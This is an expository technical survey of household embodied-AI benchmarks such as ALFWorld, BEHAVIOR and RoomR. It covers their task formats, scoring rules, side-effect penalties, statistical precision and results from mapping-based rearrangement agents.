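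Command wording varies between studies. *CAST* and *Cortex* (2026) list "move" for setting an object down, while the 2020 grammar uses "put". *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) still lists "put", along with a "slice" command that no ALFWorld task requires. If the prompt lists a different command from the one the installed version accepts, a model could plan a task correctly and fail at the last command.

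### Six task types

ALFWorld keeps six of ALFRED's seven task types. It leaves out tasks that involve slicing and tasks that use a portable container, such as carrying a spoon in a bowl. The table lists the commands each remaining type needs once the agent has found the object, assuming nothing on the way is closed.

| Task type | Example goal | Commands needed | Training | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
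| Pick and place | put some plate on countertop | take, go to, put | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in light | examine the book with the desklamp | take, go to the lamp, toggle | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean and place | clean some knife and put it in drawer | take, go to the sink, clean, go to, put | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat and place | put a hot potato in fridge | take, go to the microwave, heat, go to, put | 459 | 16 | 23 |
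| Cool and place | put a cool tomato in microwave | take, go to the fridge, cool, go to, put | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick two and place | put two pencil in drawer | take, go to, put, then find the second object and repeat | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

These sequences are short, so most of the fifty-step limit is available for searching.

A seen game repeats a combination of task type, object, receptacle and room from the training set, but the objects differ in position, number and appearance. The text doesn't show differences in appearance, so a red pencil and a blue one are both "pencil". Unseen games take place in rooms that aren't in the training set. ALFRED reserves only four rooms for its unseen validation tasks, and ALFWorld's unseen games, which are also validation tasks, probably use the same four. A high score on unseen games is therefore good evidence that an agent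 hasn't memorized the training rooms, but weaker evidence that it could cope with any kitchen.

ALFWorld also includes an expert, a hand-written program that divides the task into subgoals (find the potato, take it, find the microwave) and pursues them in order. Unlike ALFRED's planner, it searches for the target and moves on when a cabinet doesn't contain it. It also has access to facts that the agent doesn't receive. Even so, Chen and Chen found that it completed 83.6% of seen games and 90.3% of unseen ones. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reports that, with sixty steps allowed, the expert completed 116 of 140 seen games (82.9%) and 122 of 134 unseen games (91.0%). The ten extra steps made almost no difference, so a shortage of steps does not explain most of its failures. An agent can also score higher than the expert, and one that completes more than 90% of the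 unseen games may simply have avoided the expert's mistakes.

### One game, line by line

The game below is invented, but it follows the format of the sample on the project's web page, *Aligning Text and Embodied Environments for Interactive Learning*, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues. In the opening text, the agent starts in the middle of a room with a cabinet 1, a countertop 1, a fridge 1 and a microwave 1. The task is "heat some mug and put it in cabinet". The right-hand column shows the change in the stored facts, with simplified names.

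| Command | Text returned | Change in the state |
|---|---|---|
| go to countertop 1 | You arrive at loc 3. On the countertop 1, you see a mug 1, and a spoon 1. | the player's location becomes countertop 1 |
| take mug 1 from countertop 1 | You pick up the mug 1 from the countertop 1. | on(mug 1, countertop 1) gives way to holds(player, mug 1) |
| take spoon 1 from countertop 1 | Nothing happens. | none, because the agent already holds the mug |
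| go to microwave 1 | You arrive at loc 6. The microwave 1 is closed. | the player's location becomes microwave 1 |
| heat mug 1 with microwave 1 | You heat the mug 1 with the microwave 1. | adds hot(mug 1) |
| go to cabinet 1 | You arrive at loc 2. The cabinet 1 is closed. | the player's location becomes cabinet 1 |
| open cabinet 1 | You open the cabinet 1. The cabinet 1 is empty. | closed(cabinet 1) gives way to open(cabinet 1) |
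| put mug 1 in/on cabinet 1 | You won! | holds(player, mug 1) gives way to in(mug 1, cabinet 1) |

The first command changes only the agent's location, but it gives the agent the most useful information in the game. The "heat" command stands for a series of physical actions, including putting the mug in the microwave and switching it on, but the agent learns only that the command worked.

### The admissible-action list

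*Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2025) prints a complete list from a game in which the agent is looking for a knife. The agent has just opened drawer 2 and found it empty. The list has 27 entries in alphabetical order.

| Entry | Number | Reason for its presence |
|---|---|---|
| go to (receptacle) | 23 | one for every receptacle except drawer 2, where the agent is standing |
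| close drawer 2 | 1 | the drawer is open |
| examine drawer 2 | 1 | the agent is at the drawer |
| inventory | 1 | available although the agent's hands are empty |
| look | 1 | available at any location |

The list omits "open drawer 2" because the drawer is already open. It has no "take" entry because the drawer is empty, and no "put", "clean", "heat" or "cool" entry because the agent is holding nothing. If the drawer held a knife, the list would include the command to take it, so an agent could find its target from the list without reading the observation. The list doesn't rank the entries or reveal what is in the other 23 receptacles. It is also slightly broader than Côté and colleagues' original definition, which counted only commands that change the state, because it includes "examine", "inventory" and "look", which don't.

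According to Shridhar and colleagues' code page, the text version supplies the list to the researcher's program with each observation, but the visual version does not. In the text version, the researcher decides whether to pass the list to the model. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* uses both arrangements, and when it withholds the list, it gives the model the general command formats instead.

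A model without the list has to reproduce the game's names exactly. When Chen and Chen removed the list from the prompts of six models, none solved any games. One model wrote "coffee table 1" where the game required "coffeetable 1". Four of the six had trained with the list in their prompts, so their scores of zero partly reflect an unfamiliar format. But the scores also show that the list helps with spelling as well as planning.

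### What the text version leaves out

In the text version, the agent doesn't have to recognize objects by sight. A mug is called "mug 1" and keeps that number every time the agent returns to it, so the agent avoids the difficulty Tupini and colleagues had with salt and pepper shakers that look nearly identical. The opening text also lists every receptacle in the room, so the agent never has to discover that there is a fridge behind it.

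The text game also leaves out most of the kitchen's geometry. Shridhar and colleagues point out that a text game may let an agent put a large pot in a microwave that could not hold it in the visual simulator. Distance and obstacles are also left out, so "go to cabinet 4" takes one step from anywhere in the room. The game keeps only a set of location numbers from the floor plan, and these can cause odd failures. Chen and Chen describe a game in which a desk and a drawer share a location. When an agent is already at the drawer, "go to desk 1" returns "Nothing happens", and the script they were testing never found the CDs on the desk.

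In ALFRED, an agent can choose the right object and still fail to pick it up because it marked the wrong pixels. In ALFWorld's text game, "take" works whenever its preconditions hold, so grasping cannot fail for physical reasons. The agent still has to search in a sensible order, remember what it has found, meet each action's preconditions and use the right names.

In return, the games take little compute to run. They need no graphics processor, and a program can copy a game in progress. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* copies the game at every decision, once for each admissible command. Some researchers combine images with text. *AgentSpec* (2026) tests agents on seven ALFRED tasks, one of each type, and gives them camera images and a list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres. The list removes much of the need to recognise objects in the images.

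### BUTLER: from text back to images

Shridhar and colleagues originally intended the text games for training. They wanted an agent to learn in text how household tasks work and then apply that knowledge in the visual simulator without further training. Their agent, BUTLER, has three parts, which they called Vision, Brain and Body.

BUTLER's Vision module turns the camera image into a sentence. An object detector, fine-tuned on 50,000 images from ALFRED's training rooms, recognizes 73 classes of object, and a program fills the detected names into the same templates that the text game uses. The Brain module takes this sentence, the goal, the opening list of receptacles and recent observations, and generates the next command. The Body module carries out the command. For "go to", it calculates the shortest path on a map of the room that it receives in advance, so BUTLER avoids the hard problem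 of mapping an unfamiliar room. For actions on objects, it passes the detector's pixel outline to the simulator.

Brain was a small neural network that wrote its commands word by word. Shridhar and colleagues had first let it choose from the list of admissible actions, but it overfitted to the training games without learning preconditions or common sense, and it completed no tasks in the visual simulator. Writing commands word by word made trial and error impractical, because they estimated that a random ten-word command had about a 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of being valid. An agent rewarded only for success would almost never receive a reward.

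The researchers trained the agent with DAgger, a form of imitation learning. The agent plays, and at each state the expert supplies the action it would have taken. At first the expert's actions control the game, but the expert's share of control falls from 100% to 1% over 50,000 episodes. The agent thus learns what to do after its own mistakes, which it could not learn from a fixed set of perfect demonstrations. After the game replied "Nothing happens", the network tended to write the same failed command again, so the researchers had it try up to five alternatives. Without that correction, success on seen text games fell from 40% to 19%, and when they also replaced DAgger with fixed demonstrations, it fell to 10%.

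The main experiment then moved the trained agent into the visual simulator. These are the success rates for agents trained on all six task types.

| Test condition | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| BUTLER's Brain in the text game | 40% | 35% |
| Visual simulator, with perfect recognition and instant movement | 37% | 26% |
| Visual simulator, with BUTLER's own Vision and Body | 19% | 10% |
| Visual simulator, same network trained on fixed demonstrations | 6% | 5% |

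In unseen rooms, BUTLER's success rate was nine percentage points lower than in text when objects had to fit into real spaces, even with perfect recognition and movement. It fell another sixteen points when the agent had to use its own detector and path planner. The first drop is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because Shridhar and colleagues trained eight versions of the agent and chose the one that did best in text. For heating tasks, where they trained a separate agent, success in unseen rooms fell from 83% in text to 60% with perfect recognition and movement, and to 16% with BUTLER's own detector and path planner.

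Chen and Chen report that language-model agents now complete about 90% of the text games. The comparable 2020 result is the 35% in the table's first row, not the 10% that BUTLER achieved from images. Text-game scores include neither of the two losses.

Turning images into text helped BUTLER. It completed 10.1% of the unseen tasks, while two versions that received image features directly completed 6.0% and 4.5%. However, the differences are small and all three scores are low.

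Shridhar and colleagues also tested whether an agent would do better by training in the visual simulator from the start. They trained one agent in text, one in the simulator and one in a mixture of the two, each for 50,000 episodes, and tested all three in the simulator with perfect recognition and movement. In unseen rooms, the text-trained agent completed 34.3% of tasks and the other two each completed 23.1%. In seen rooms, the simulator-trained agent did best, completing 33.6%, against 27.1% for the text-trained agent and 21.4% for the mixture. They concluded that training in text generalizes better, perhaps because physical failures don't interrupt the learning. The evidence for this is modest, because the text-trained agent completed about fifteen more tasks than the simulator-trained agent in unseen rooms and about nine fewer in seen rooms, and all the figures are peak results, not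 averages. The difference in speed was much clearer, at 6.1 training episodes per second in text against 0.9 in the simulator.

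## How the final state of the room is scored

When an episode ends, a program compares the simulator's record of the room with the goal and calculates a score. Household benchmarks do this in two main ways. Some check a list of goal conditions, such as "the mug is clean" and "the mug is in a cabinet". Others compare each object's position with a target position, which suits tasks where the agent has to put a room back as it was.

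### Checking goal conditions

Suppose a goal has K conditions, g₁ to g_K, and the episode ends in state s_T. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, define task success as

Success = 1 if g₁(s_T) ∧ g₂(s_T) ∧ … ∧ g_K(s_T), and 0 otherwise,

where ∧ means "and". The result depends only on the state of the room, so an agent gains nothing by declaring a task finished when it isn't.

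Goal-condition success gives partial credit. It is the number of conditions that hold at the end, divided by K. *ALFRED* illustrates it with the task "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", which has four conditions:

1. A potato is sliced.
2. A potato slice is hot.
3. A potato slice is on a counter.
4. The same slice is both hot and on a counter.

An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter scores 2/4. If it also heats a second slice and leaves that one in the microwave, it scores 3/4. Without the fourth condition, this agent would pass with a cold slice on the counter.

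ALFRED's tasks have 2.55 conditions on average, so partial credit comes in large steps. An agent can also earn partial credit by accident. In unseen test rooms, the highest average goal-condition success among ALFRED's early networks was 7.3%, while a version that received no camera images reached 6.6%. Scores this low barely measure whether an agent can use what it sees.

ALFRED also reports a version of each score that takes the length of the episode into account:

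p = s × L* / max(L*, L̂).

Here s is the original score, L* is the number of actions in the expert demonstration, and L̂ is the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the demonstration gets half the credit, and one that takes fewer gets no bonus. The people who completed 91.0% of the tasks scored 85.8% on this measure. The demonstrations involve no searching, so an agent can lose credit by opening a cabinet to see what is inside.

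In 2020, Batra and colleagues instead recommended reporting efficiency measures such as time and energy separately, because users differ in how much they care about each. A path-weighted score of 50% could mean that an agent completed every task at half the demonstration's speed, or that it completed half of the tasks at full speed.

### BEHAVIOR's goal language

ALFRED's goals come from seven task types. *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) covers 100 household activities, including packing lunches and washing pots, and introduces a more flexible language for writing their goals, the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language (BDDL). BDDL borrows its notation from PDDL but describes only states, not actions, because the agent acts through a physics simulator.

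One of their examples is serving snacks. Two sausages start in the oven, two cherries start in the fridge, and two trays are on the counter. With shortened names, the part of the goal about the sausages is:

```
(exists (?tray - tray)
  (and
    (forall (?sausage - sausage)
      (ontop ?sausage ?tray))
    (forall (?cherry - cherry)
      (not (ontop ?cherry ?tray)))))
```

This requires one tray to hold all the sausages and none of the cherries. Either tray will do. The scoring program therefore expands the goal into two options, one for each tray. Each option C_i contains four statements about particular objects: two that a sausage is on the tray and two that a cherry is not. The score is the best fraction that any option achieves:

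Q = max_i (number of true statements in C_i / number of statements in C_i).

If the agent puts both sausages on tray 1, Q is 1. If it puts one sausage on each tray, three of the four statements in each option are true, so Q is 0.75. But Q is already 0.5 at the start, because neither cherry is on a tray. A partial score on a goal with negative conditions should therefore be compared with the score of an agent that does nothing.

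According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules*, the benchmark's public competition now ranks entries by partial credit. An entry's score in the 2026 contest is the fraction of goal predicates that hold at the end of each episode, averaged across 100 tasks, so an entry that gets most of the way through many tasks can beat one that fully completes more tasks.

The goals reflect individual opinions about what counts as finished. Srivastava and colleagues collected two definitions of each activity from freelancers without training in logic, who built the goals from visual blocks. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) has only one definition for each of its 1,000 activities. An agent that packs a lunch sensibly could still fail because the person who wrote the goal packs lunches differently.

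### Comparing objects with their target positions

RoomR's task needs a different kind of score, because its goal is a particular arrangement that the agent has seen. Weihs, Deitke and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Room Rearrangement*, record four facts about each object: its position and rotation, how far open it is, the corners of the box that encloses it, and whether it is broken. They then use three rules to decide whether the object matches its target:

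- An object that the agent can pick up matches if its box and the target box have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. The IoU is the volume the boxes share, divided by the total volume they cover.
- An object that opens but can't be picked up, such as a fridge, matches if its openness is within 0.2 of the target on a scale from 0 to 1.
- A broken object never matches.

The first rule allows larger objects to be further out of place. If a box moves sideways by a fraction f of its width, the IoU is (1 − f)/(1 + f), which is at least 0.5 when f is at most one third. A mug 9 centimetres wide can be 3 centimetres off, and a laptop 30 centimetres wide can be 10 centimetres off. The rule doesn't check rotation separately, so an upside-down mug in the right place still matches.

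Scoring placement by a fixed distance is more lenient for small objects, relative to their size. AI Habitat's *Habitat Rearrangement Challenge 2022* required the target object to be within 15 centimetres of its goal position, so a mug 9 centimetres wide could be off by more than its own width and still pass.

RoomR has four measures. Let M_start be the set of objects that don't match their targets when the agent begins restoring the room, and M_end the set that don't match when it finishes.

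- Success = 1 if M_end is empty, and 0 otherwise.
- %FixedStrict = 0 if M_end contains any object that was not in M_start. Otherwise, it is 1 − |M_end| / |M_start|, where the vertical bars mean the number of objects in the set.
- %Energy Remaining = Σ D(s_i, s_i*) / Σ D(s_i⁰, s_i*). The sums cover every object i, with s_i⁰ as its starting state, s_i as its final state and s_i* as its target.
- #Changed = the number of objects whose position or openness the agent changed. A high or low number isn't good or bad in itself.

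The energy D measures how far an object is from its target, from 0 for a match to 1. For an object the agent can pick up, D = 0.5 × max(0, 0.5 − IoU) if its bounding box overlaps the target box, where IoU is the intersection over union of the two boxes. If the boxes don't overlap, D = 0.5 + 0.5 × min(d/2, 1), where d is the gap between them in metres. Energy therefore jumps from just under 0.25 to at least 0.5 when the boxes stop overlapping. A fridge has an energy of either 0 or 1. A broken vase has an energy of 1, the same as an intact vase two metres from its place, although the agent could still put the intact one back.

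### A worked example

Suppose four objects are out of place in a kitchen. The mug has a gap of 1.2 metres and an energy of 0.8, the bowl and kettle each have a gap of 0.4 metres and an energy of 0.6, and the pan has a gap of at least 2 metres and an energy of 1.0. The total energy is 3.0.

The agent restores the mug, bowl and pan, but puts the kettle down about two thirds of its width from the right place, which gives an IoU of 0.2 and an energy of 0.15. In a second version of the episode, it also takes a plate that started in the right place and pushes it out of place by the same proportion of the plate's width.

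| Measure | Kettle slightly out of place | Kettle and plate slightly out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | 0 |
| %FixedStrict | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 | 0 |
| %Energy Remaining | 0.15/3.0 = 0.05 | 0.30/3.0 = 0.10 |
| #Changed | 4 | 5 |
| Share of the original four objects restored | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last row, which isn't one of RoomR's measures, is the score from checking only the objects the agent was supposed to move, so it doesn't change when the plate moves. When the plate moves, %FixedStrict falls to 0, the same score an idle agent would get, although the kitchen is much tidier than it was. %Energy Remaining describes this episode better, since an idle agent would score 1.0. It also reflects the agent's progress in moving the kettle closer. If the agent had left the kettle where it was, %Energy Remaining in the first version would have been 0.20, but %FixedStrict would still have been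 0.75.

%Energy Remaining can also rise above 1 if the agent makes the room worse. In the test rooms, one of Weihs and colleagues' early agents averaged 1.11 on this measure and 6.3% on %FixedStrict, while another averaged 0.98 and 5.3%. The first agent did better on %FixedStrict but worse on %Energy Remaining, so a paper that reported only one measure could mislead its readers.

### Penalties for side effects

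Batra and colleagues wanted a separate pass-or-fail "do no harm" test, with failure reducing the completion score to zero. In its simplest form, the test checks that every object outside the task is still close to its starting position. A designer could relax it for objects that don't matter, or add limits on the forces on objects. RoomR's %FixedStrict works much like the simple version, but most household benchmarks check less.

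| Benchmark | Unrelated object displaced | Fridge left open | Tap left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED and ALFWorld | no penalty | no penalty | no penalty |
| RoomR | Success and %FixedStrict become 0 | Success and %FixedStrict become 0 | not recorded |
| AsgardBench (kitchens) | no penalty | task fails | task fails |
| BEHAVIOR, 2021 | separate measure | separate measure | separate measure |
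| BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026 | no penalty | no penalty | no penalty |

The entries marked "no penalty" assume that the goal doesn't mention the object. RoomR's penalty for an open fridge rarely matters, because the standard "open" command moves a door directly to its target position. An agent using it can't open a fridge that should be closed.

AsgardBench (Tupini et al.) requires the kitchen to be "in a reasonable state" at the end, which it defines as having the fridge closed and the faucet off. This catches two common mistakes, but an agent can still leave every item from the sink on the counter.

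The 2021 version of BEHAVIOR measured disturbance more broadly. Kinematic disarrangement is the total distance the agent moves things, and logical disarrangement is the number of changes it makes to the room's true-or-false states. Neither affects Q. Even a perfect agent would have values above zero, since the task itself requires changes. Srivastava and colleagues therefore proposed comparing an agent's values with those of people doing the same activity in virtual reality. The BEHAVIOR Challenge no longer lists either measure. Its secondary measures are time, distance travelled and hand movement, which only break ties. A robot could therefore knock over a lamp without losing its place in the ranking.

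Checking only the final state also misses harm that leaves no trace in it. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that closes a microwave door while a cat is in the way. A check at the end could find the microwave closed as instructed and detect no problem. Their program checks for harm after every step, and if it finds any, the episode counts as harmful even if the agent stops or refuses afterwards. In 2022, AI Habitat used a cruder safeguard that failed an episode if the agent applied more than 10 kilonewtons of force at once or 100 in total.

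In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), the evaluator tracks goals such as keeping a television on throughout the episode, because a condition like this can become true and later become false again.

A binary score doesn't reflect damage in failed episodes too. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) shows a bedside cabinet tipping over during a failed attempt to rearrange a room, and its lamp falling into a gap between the furniture. In another failed episode, pieces of cut food scatter into the sink and stay there. Both episodes score zero, the same as if the agent had done nothing, although doing nothing would have been better for the owner.

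### Step limits and stopping rules

Under the standard ALFWorld rule, as described in *EVOKE* (2026), an episode succeeds if the environment reports completion within 50 actions. The episode ends at that point, so the agent doesn't have to recognize that it has finished. It also can't close the cabinet it has just put a mug in, so penalizing open doors would be unfair unless the rules changed. The 2022 Habitat challenge required the agent to issue a stop command as well as put the object in place, so an agent that never recognizes it has finished could do well in ALFWorld but score zero in Habitat.

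Tupini and colleagues set step limits that depend on the task. Their program generates a known solution for each task, and an agent normally gets 1.5 times as many steps as that solution takes, with a minimum of 15. It can continue to twice as many, with a minimum of 20, if it has recently completed a new subgoal or used an object that it hadn't touched in the previous ten steps. An episode also ends after ten impossible actions in a row, or when the agent repeats the same action or sequence more than eight times. They chose these rules by looking at agents' runs, and acknowledge that an agent might have succeeded with more steps.

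How much this matters depends on why agents run out of steps. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* counts a failed ALFWorld game as stuck if its last ten commands include at most three different ones. The paper's basic agent failed 92 games and was stuck in 54 of them. A success rate counts all 92 the same way, although more steps would probably have made little difference in the 54 stuck games and might have led to success in some of the other 38.

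The BEHAVIOR Challenge also limits thinking time. By default, a robot gets 1.5 times as many simulator steps as people needed on average, and a total time budget of one second per step. After the first request, the time the model takes to choose actions counts against this budget, and a robot that exceeds it scores zero. A slow model can therefore score lower than it would on a similar household task in AI2-THOR, which does not limit thinking time.

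### How precise is a rate from 134 games?

Each of ALFWorld's 134 unseen games is worth about 0.75 percentage points. The best model that Chen and Chen tested completed 123 of them, or 91.8%. If the games were a random sample from a much larger set, the model's success rate on the full set could be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

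With p = 123/134, n = 134 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is 85.9% to 95.4%. Another agent that scored 88% on the same test could easily be just as good.

The range is much wider for individual task types. Only 17 of the unseen games require two objects. An agent that completed 16 of them would score 94%, with a confidence interval from 73% to 99%.

These small groups also affect the overall score if researchers average the six task types equally. *ECOS* (2026) calculates this "macro" success rate as

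(100/6) × Σ k_c/n_c,

where k_c is the number of successes in task type c and n_c is the number of games. One two-object game is then worth 0.98 points, while one of the 31 cleaning games is worth 0.54. An agent that failed every two-object game and completed everything else would score 87.3% by the ordinary count and 83.3% by the macro average. Comparing one paper's ordinary rate with another's macro rate could produce a four-point difference between identical agents.

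Researchers can compare two agents more precisely by looking at the games where their results differ. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, the basic agent completed 42 unseen games, and a version that looked one step ahead completed 79. Only one of the two agents completed the game in 45 cases, and in 41 of these it was the version that looked ahead. If the two were equally good, each of those 45 games would be equally likely to favour either one. The exact McNemar test gives a probability of about 9 in a billion for a split at least this uneven.

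An agent that wins every game its rival wins still needs at least six more wins to pass this test at the usual 5% threshold. That is a lead of 4.5 percentage points, and the lead has to be larger if the rival wins any games that the agent loses.

Repeated runs help with a different source of error, which is variation between runs. The BEHAVIOR Challenge warns that the same robot program can get different results from the same starting point, and it forbids entrants from selecting their best runs. *EVOKE* trains and tests its models several times, then calculates intervals by repeatedly drawing games at random, keeping all the results from each game together. Keeping them together matters because three attempts at one game give less information about performance on new games than one attempt at each of three games.

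None of these calculations accounts for how few kitchens the test covers. The unseen games probably take place in only four rooms, so an agent that handles one room's layout badly may fail many games for the same reason. The interval from 85.9% to 95.4% treats the games as independent, so it is too narrow for a claim about kitchens in general. More games in the same four rooms would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

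## Restoring a remembered room and tidying without instructions

RoomR has more test rooms than ALFWorld. Weihs and colleagues reserved 20 of AI2-THOR's 120 rooms for testing, five of each type, and another 20 for validation. They generated 50 tasks in each room, for a total of 6,000, including 1,000 in the test rooms.

An episode has two stages. In the walkthrough, the agent explores the room in its goal state for up to 250 actions, without moving anything. The program then removes the agent and changes one to five objects. In the unshuffle stage, the agent returns to the same starting point and tries to put everything back from memory.

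### How RoomR generates a task

A program creates each task in five steps:

1. It places the agent at a random point on the floor grid, facing one of four directions.
2. It shuffles every movable object in the room, so that the background differs between tasks. It never hides an object inside a fridge or cabinet.
3. It selects one to five objects. At most one of them is something that opens but that the agent can't carry, such as a fridge or a drawer.
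4. It moves the selected objects to random places and opens the fridge or drawer by a random amount. This is the goal state, which the agent explores in the walkthrough.
5. It randomizes the same objects again. This is the state the agent has to fix.

RoomR's goal state is therefore as random as the state the agent finds when it returns. *A Simple Approach for Visual Rearrangement* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson et al., 2022) illustrates one task in which the toilet paper belongs on the bathroom floor. An agent that relied on common sense would put it somewhere else and fail. RoomR can test memory and perception, but not whether an agent knows what a tidy room looks like.

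The generator also leaves out ordinary cases in which objects start inside receptacles, can't go back until the agent clears their place, or have to swap places with each other. *Task Planning for Object Rearrangement in Multi-room Environments* (2024) includes these cases in MoPOR, a larger test set with up to 40 objects.

Two of the 84 commands available to agents in RoomR partly automate the task. If an agent puts an object down within 1.5 metres of its goal position, with that position in view, the simulator moves the object exactly into place. The agent has to remember roughly where a mug stood, but not which way its handle pointed. The "open" command moves a door or drawer straight to its target position, so an agent could try it on everything in the room and fix any door or drawer without remembering anything.

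### One phase or two

Besides the two-phase version described above, in which the walkthrough comes first, Weihs and colleagues made an easier, one-phase version. At every step, the agent receives two images from the same viewpoint, one of the room as it is and one of the room as it should be. It has to spot the differences and act on them, but it doesn't need to remember the goal.

Their two-phase agent is a neural network with a simple form of memory. During the walkthrough, it saves each image with its position at the time. In the unshuffle stage, it retrieves the image saved nearest its current position and compares it with its current view. The researchers trained the agent for the walkthrough with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for seeing new objects. They trained it for the unshuffle stage to imitate an expert program that has access to the full state of both rooms. Some versions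 also build a map of where objects are. Training took about 75 million steps.

These are the results in the test rooms. %FixedStrict is again the share of displaced objects that the agent restores, or zero if it displaces anything else.

| Agent | Tasks completed | %FixedStrict |
|---|---|---|
| One-phase | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| One-phase, with object map | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Two-phase | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Two-phase, with object map | 0.3% | 1.4% |
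| Expert program with full access to the state | 83.4% | 91.2% |

One two-phase agent completed two of the 1,000 tasks, and the other completed three. They mostly left the room alone, changing an average of 0.4 objects per episode, while the expert changed 2.3. A perfect score is hard to reach even with full information. The expert has it and still fails some tasks, because it follows a simple greedy strategy and an object can fall and block its path.

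Weihs and colleagues argue that the two versions would be effectively the same if the agent explored the whole room during the walkthrough, so they attribute most of the gap to incomplete exploration and difficulties in training. This is plausible, because the agent saves exact copies of its images. But the one-phase agents needed no memory or prior exploration, and the best of them still completed only 3.2% of the test tasks and 8.2% of the tasks in its own training set. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in recognizing what had changed and acting on it.

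### Replacing the single network with explicit maps

In 2022, two groups had the agent build a record of each state of the room, compare the two records and then carry out a plan, instead of training one network to do the whole task.

*Continuous Scene Representations for Embodied AI* (Gadre, Ehsani and colleagues, 2022) represents the room as a graph, with a node for each object and an edge for each pair of objects. Each node and edge is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from the image. These numbers can capture where on the stove a kettle is, while a conventional graph might record only that it is on the stove. The researchers trained the network to give the same pair of objects similar numbers from different viewpoints.

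To find out what has moved, the method uses two descriptions of each object. One describes the object itself and should stay the same wherever it goes, while the other describes the object in its surroundings. If a kettle in the second graph matches a kettle in the first on the object description but not on the surroundings, it has probably moved. The agent then plans a route to the kettle and from there to its old position.

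This method completed 0.4% of the two-phase test tasks, against 0.3% for Weihs and colleagues' best two-phase agent. %FixedStrict rose from 1.4% to 1.9%, but the rooms ended up further from their goal states than they had started, with 117% of the original energy remaining. The method also ignores whether things are open or closed. Its main advantage was that it needed no training on rearrangement to come close to the earlier results and slightly beat some of them.

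Trabucco and colleagues' method made a larger difference. It builds two three-dimensional maps and works in five steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

1. **Map the goal state.** An image-recognition network, Mask R-CNN, labels the pixels that belong to each object. A depth image gives their distance, so the program can enter each label in a grid of cubes five centimetres wide. Another network suggests where to look. When the agent sees an occupied cube again, the program replaces its stored values m with εm + (1 − ε)v, where v is the new estimate and ε is 0.5. If the network is 90% confident that a cube contains part of a mug, the stored value rises from 0 to 0.45, and to 0.675 after a second identical view. Because any value above zero counts as an object, one wrong label can add a mug that doesn't exist. Later views reduce its value but never bring it to zero.

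2. **Map the shuffled room.** The agent explores again and fills in a second map. This uses up steps, and running out of time was the most common reason for failure.

3. **Match the objects.** The program treats touching cubes with the same label as one object. It then pairs objects of the same class across the two maps, choosing the pairs with the smallest total difference in average colour. Two objects of the same class less than a metre apart can merge into one. Colour is also a crude guide. When the researchers compared more detailed image features instead, %FixedStrict rose from 16.6% to 23.6%.

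4. **Find the differences.** Any pair more than five centimetres apart counts as moved. A mistake in either map can therefore send the agent to move something that was already in the right place. This was the second most common reason for failure.

5. **Move the objects.** The agent picks up each object in turn and carries it to its position on the first map. It restored more than 30% of objects that were within about 0.3 metres of their goals, but fewer than 20% of those more than about 4.2 metres away. In the toilet-paper task, it identified the right object and then put it on the bathtub instead of the floor.

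The agent did as well with fewer than five places to search as it did with more, and it displaced fewer objects by mistake. Exploring more produces a fuller map, which includes more real objects but also creates more chances to detect a difference that isn't there.

Both groups replaced parts of their methods with correct information from the simulator to find out which parts held them back.

| Method | Tasks completed | %FixedStrict |
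|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues' graph | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| … with ideal exploration and correct object boxes | 2.2% | 5.9% |
| … and correct matches between objects | 10.0% | 27.0% |
| Trabucco and colleagues' maps | 4.7% | 16.6% |
| … with correct search locations | 6.1% | 19.8% |
| … with correct object labels | 37.6% | 59.3% |
| … with both | 38.3% | 59.5% |

Giving the mapping method the correct search locations made little difference, but giving it correct labels increased the number of completed tasks eightfold. For the graph method, the largest gain came from correct matches. These two results may have the same explanation. If a room contains only one kettle, a correct label is enough to match it across the two maps. Gadre and colleagues' method discards the labels, so it has to match the kettle by appearance.

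The comparison with the 2021 agents isn't quite fair, because those agents received colour images without depth, and some of the improvement may come from the extra sensor. Still, Trabucco and colleagues needed only two million labelled images for training, and their agent completed about 46 of the 1,000 test tasks, far more than any earlier method.

### The best results since 2022

*SplatR* (P S, Melnik and Nandi, 2024) builds a more detailed memory with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs. Once the program has fitted the blobs to the walkthrough images, it can draw the remembered room from any viewpoint. When the agent returns, the program draws the goal state from the agent's position and compares that picture with the camera image, patch by patch. This effectively turns the two-phase task into the one-phase task. Fitting the blobs takes 20 to 30 minutes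 per room.

P S and colleagues compare their method with several others:

| Method | Tasks completed | %FixedStrict |
|---|---|---|
| 3D mapping (2022) | 4.7% | 16.6% |
| TIDEE (2022) | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| TIDEE, with "open-everything" | 11.7% | 28.9% |
| CAVR (2024), which compares 3D point clouds | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| SplatR (2024) | 3.85% | 36.4% |

SplatR has the highest %FixedStrict, but P S and colleagues tested it on only 26 tasks, of which it completed one. The 95% interval for its completion rate runs from 0.7% to 18.9%, which is too wide to show whether it completes tasks more or less often than the others. It also can't open or close things, so it fails every task that involves a door or drawer, even if it handles the rest correctly.

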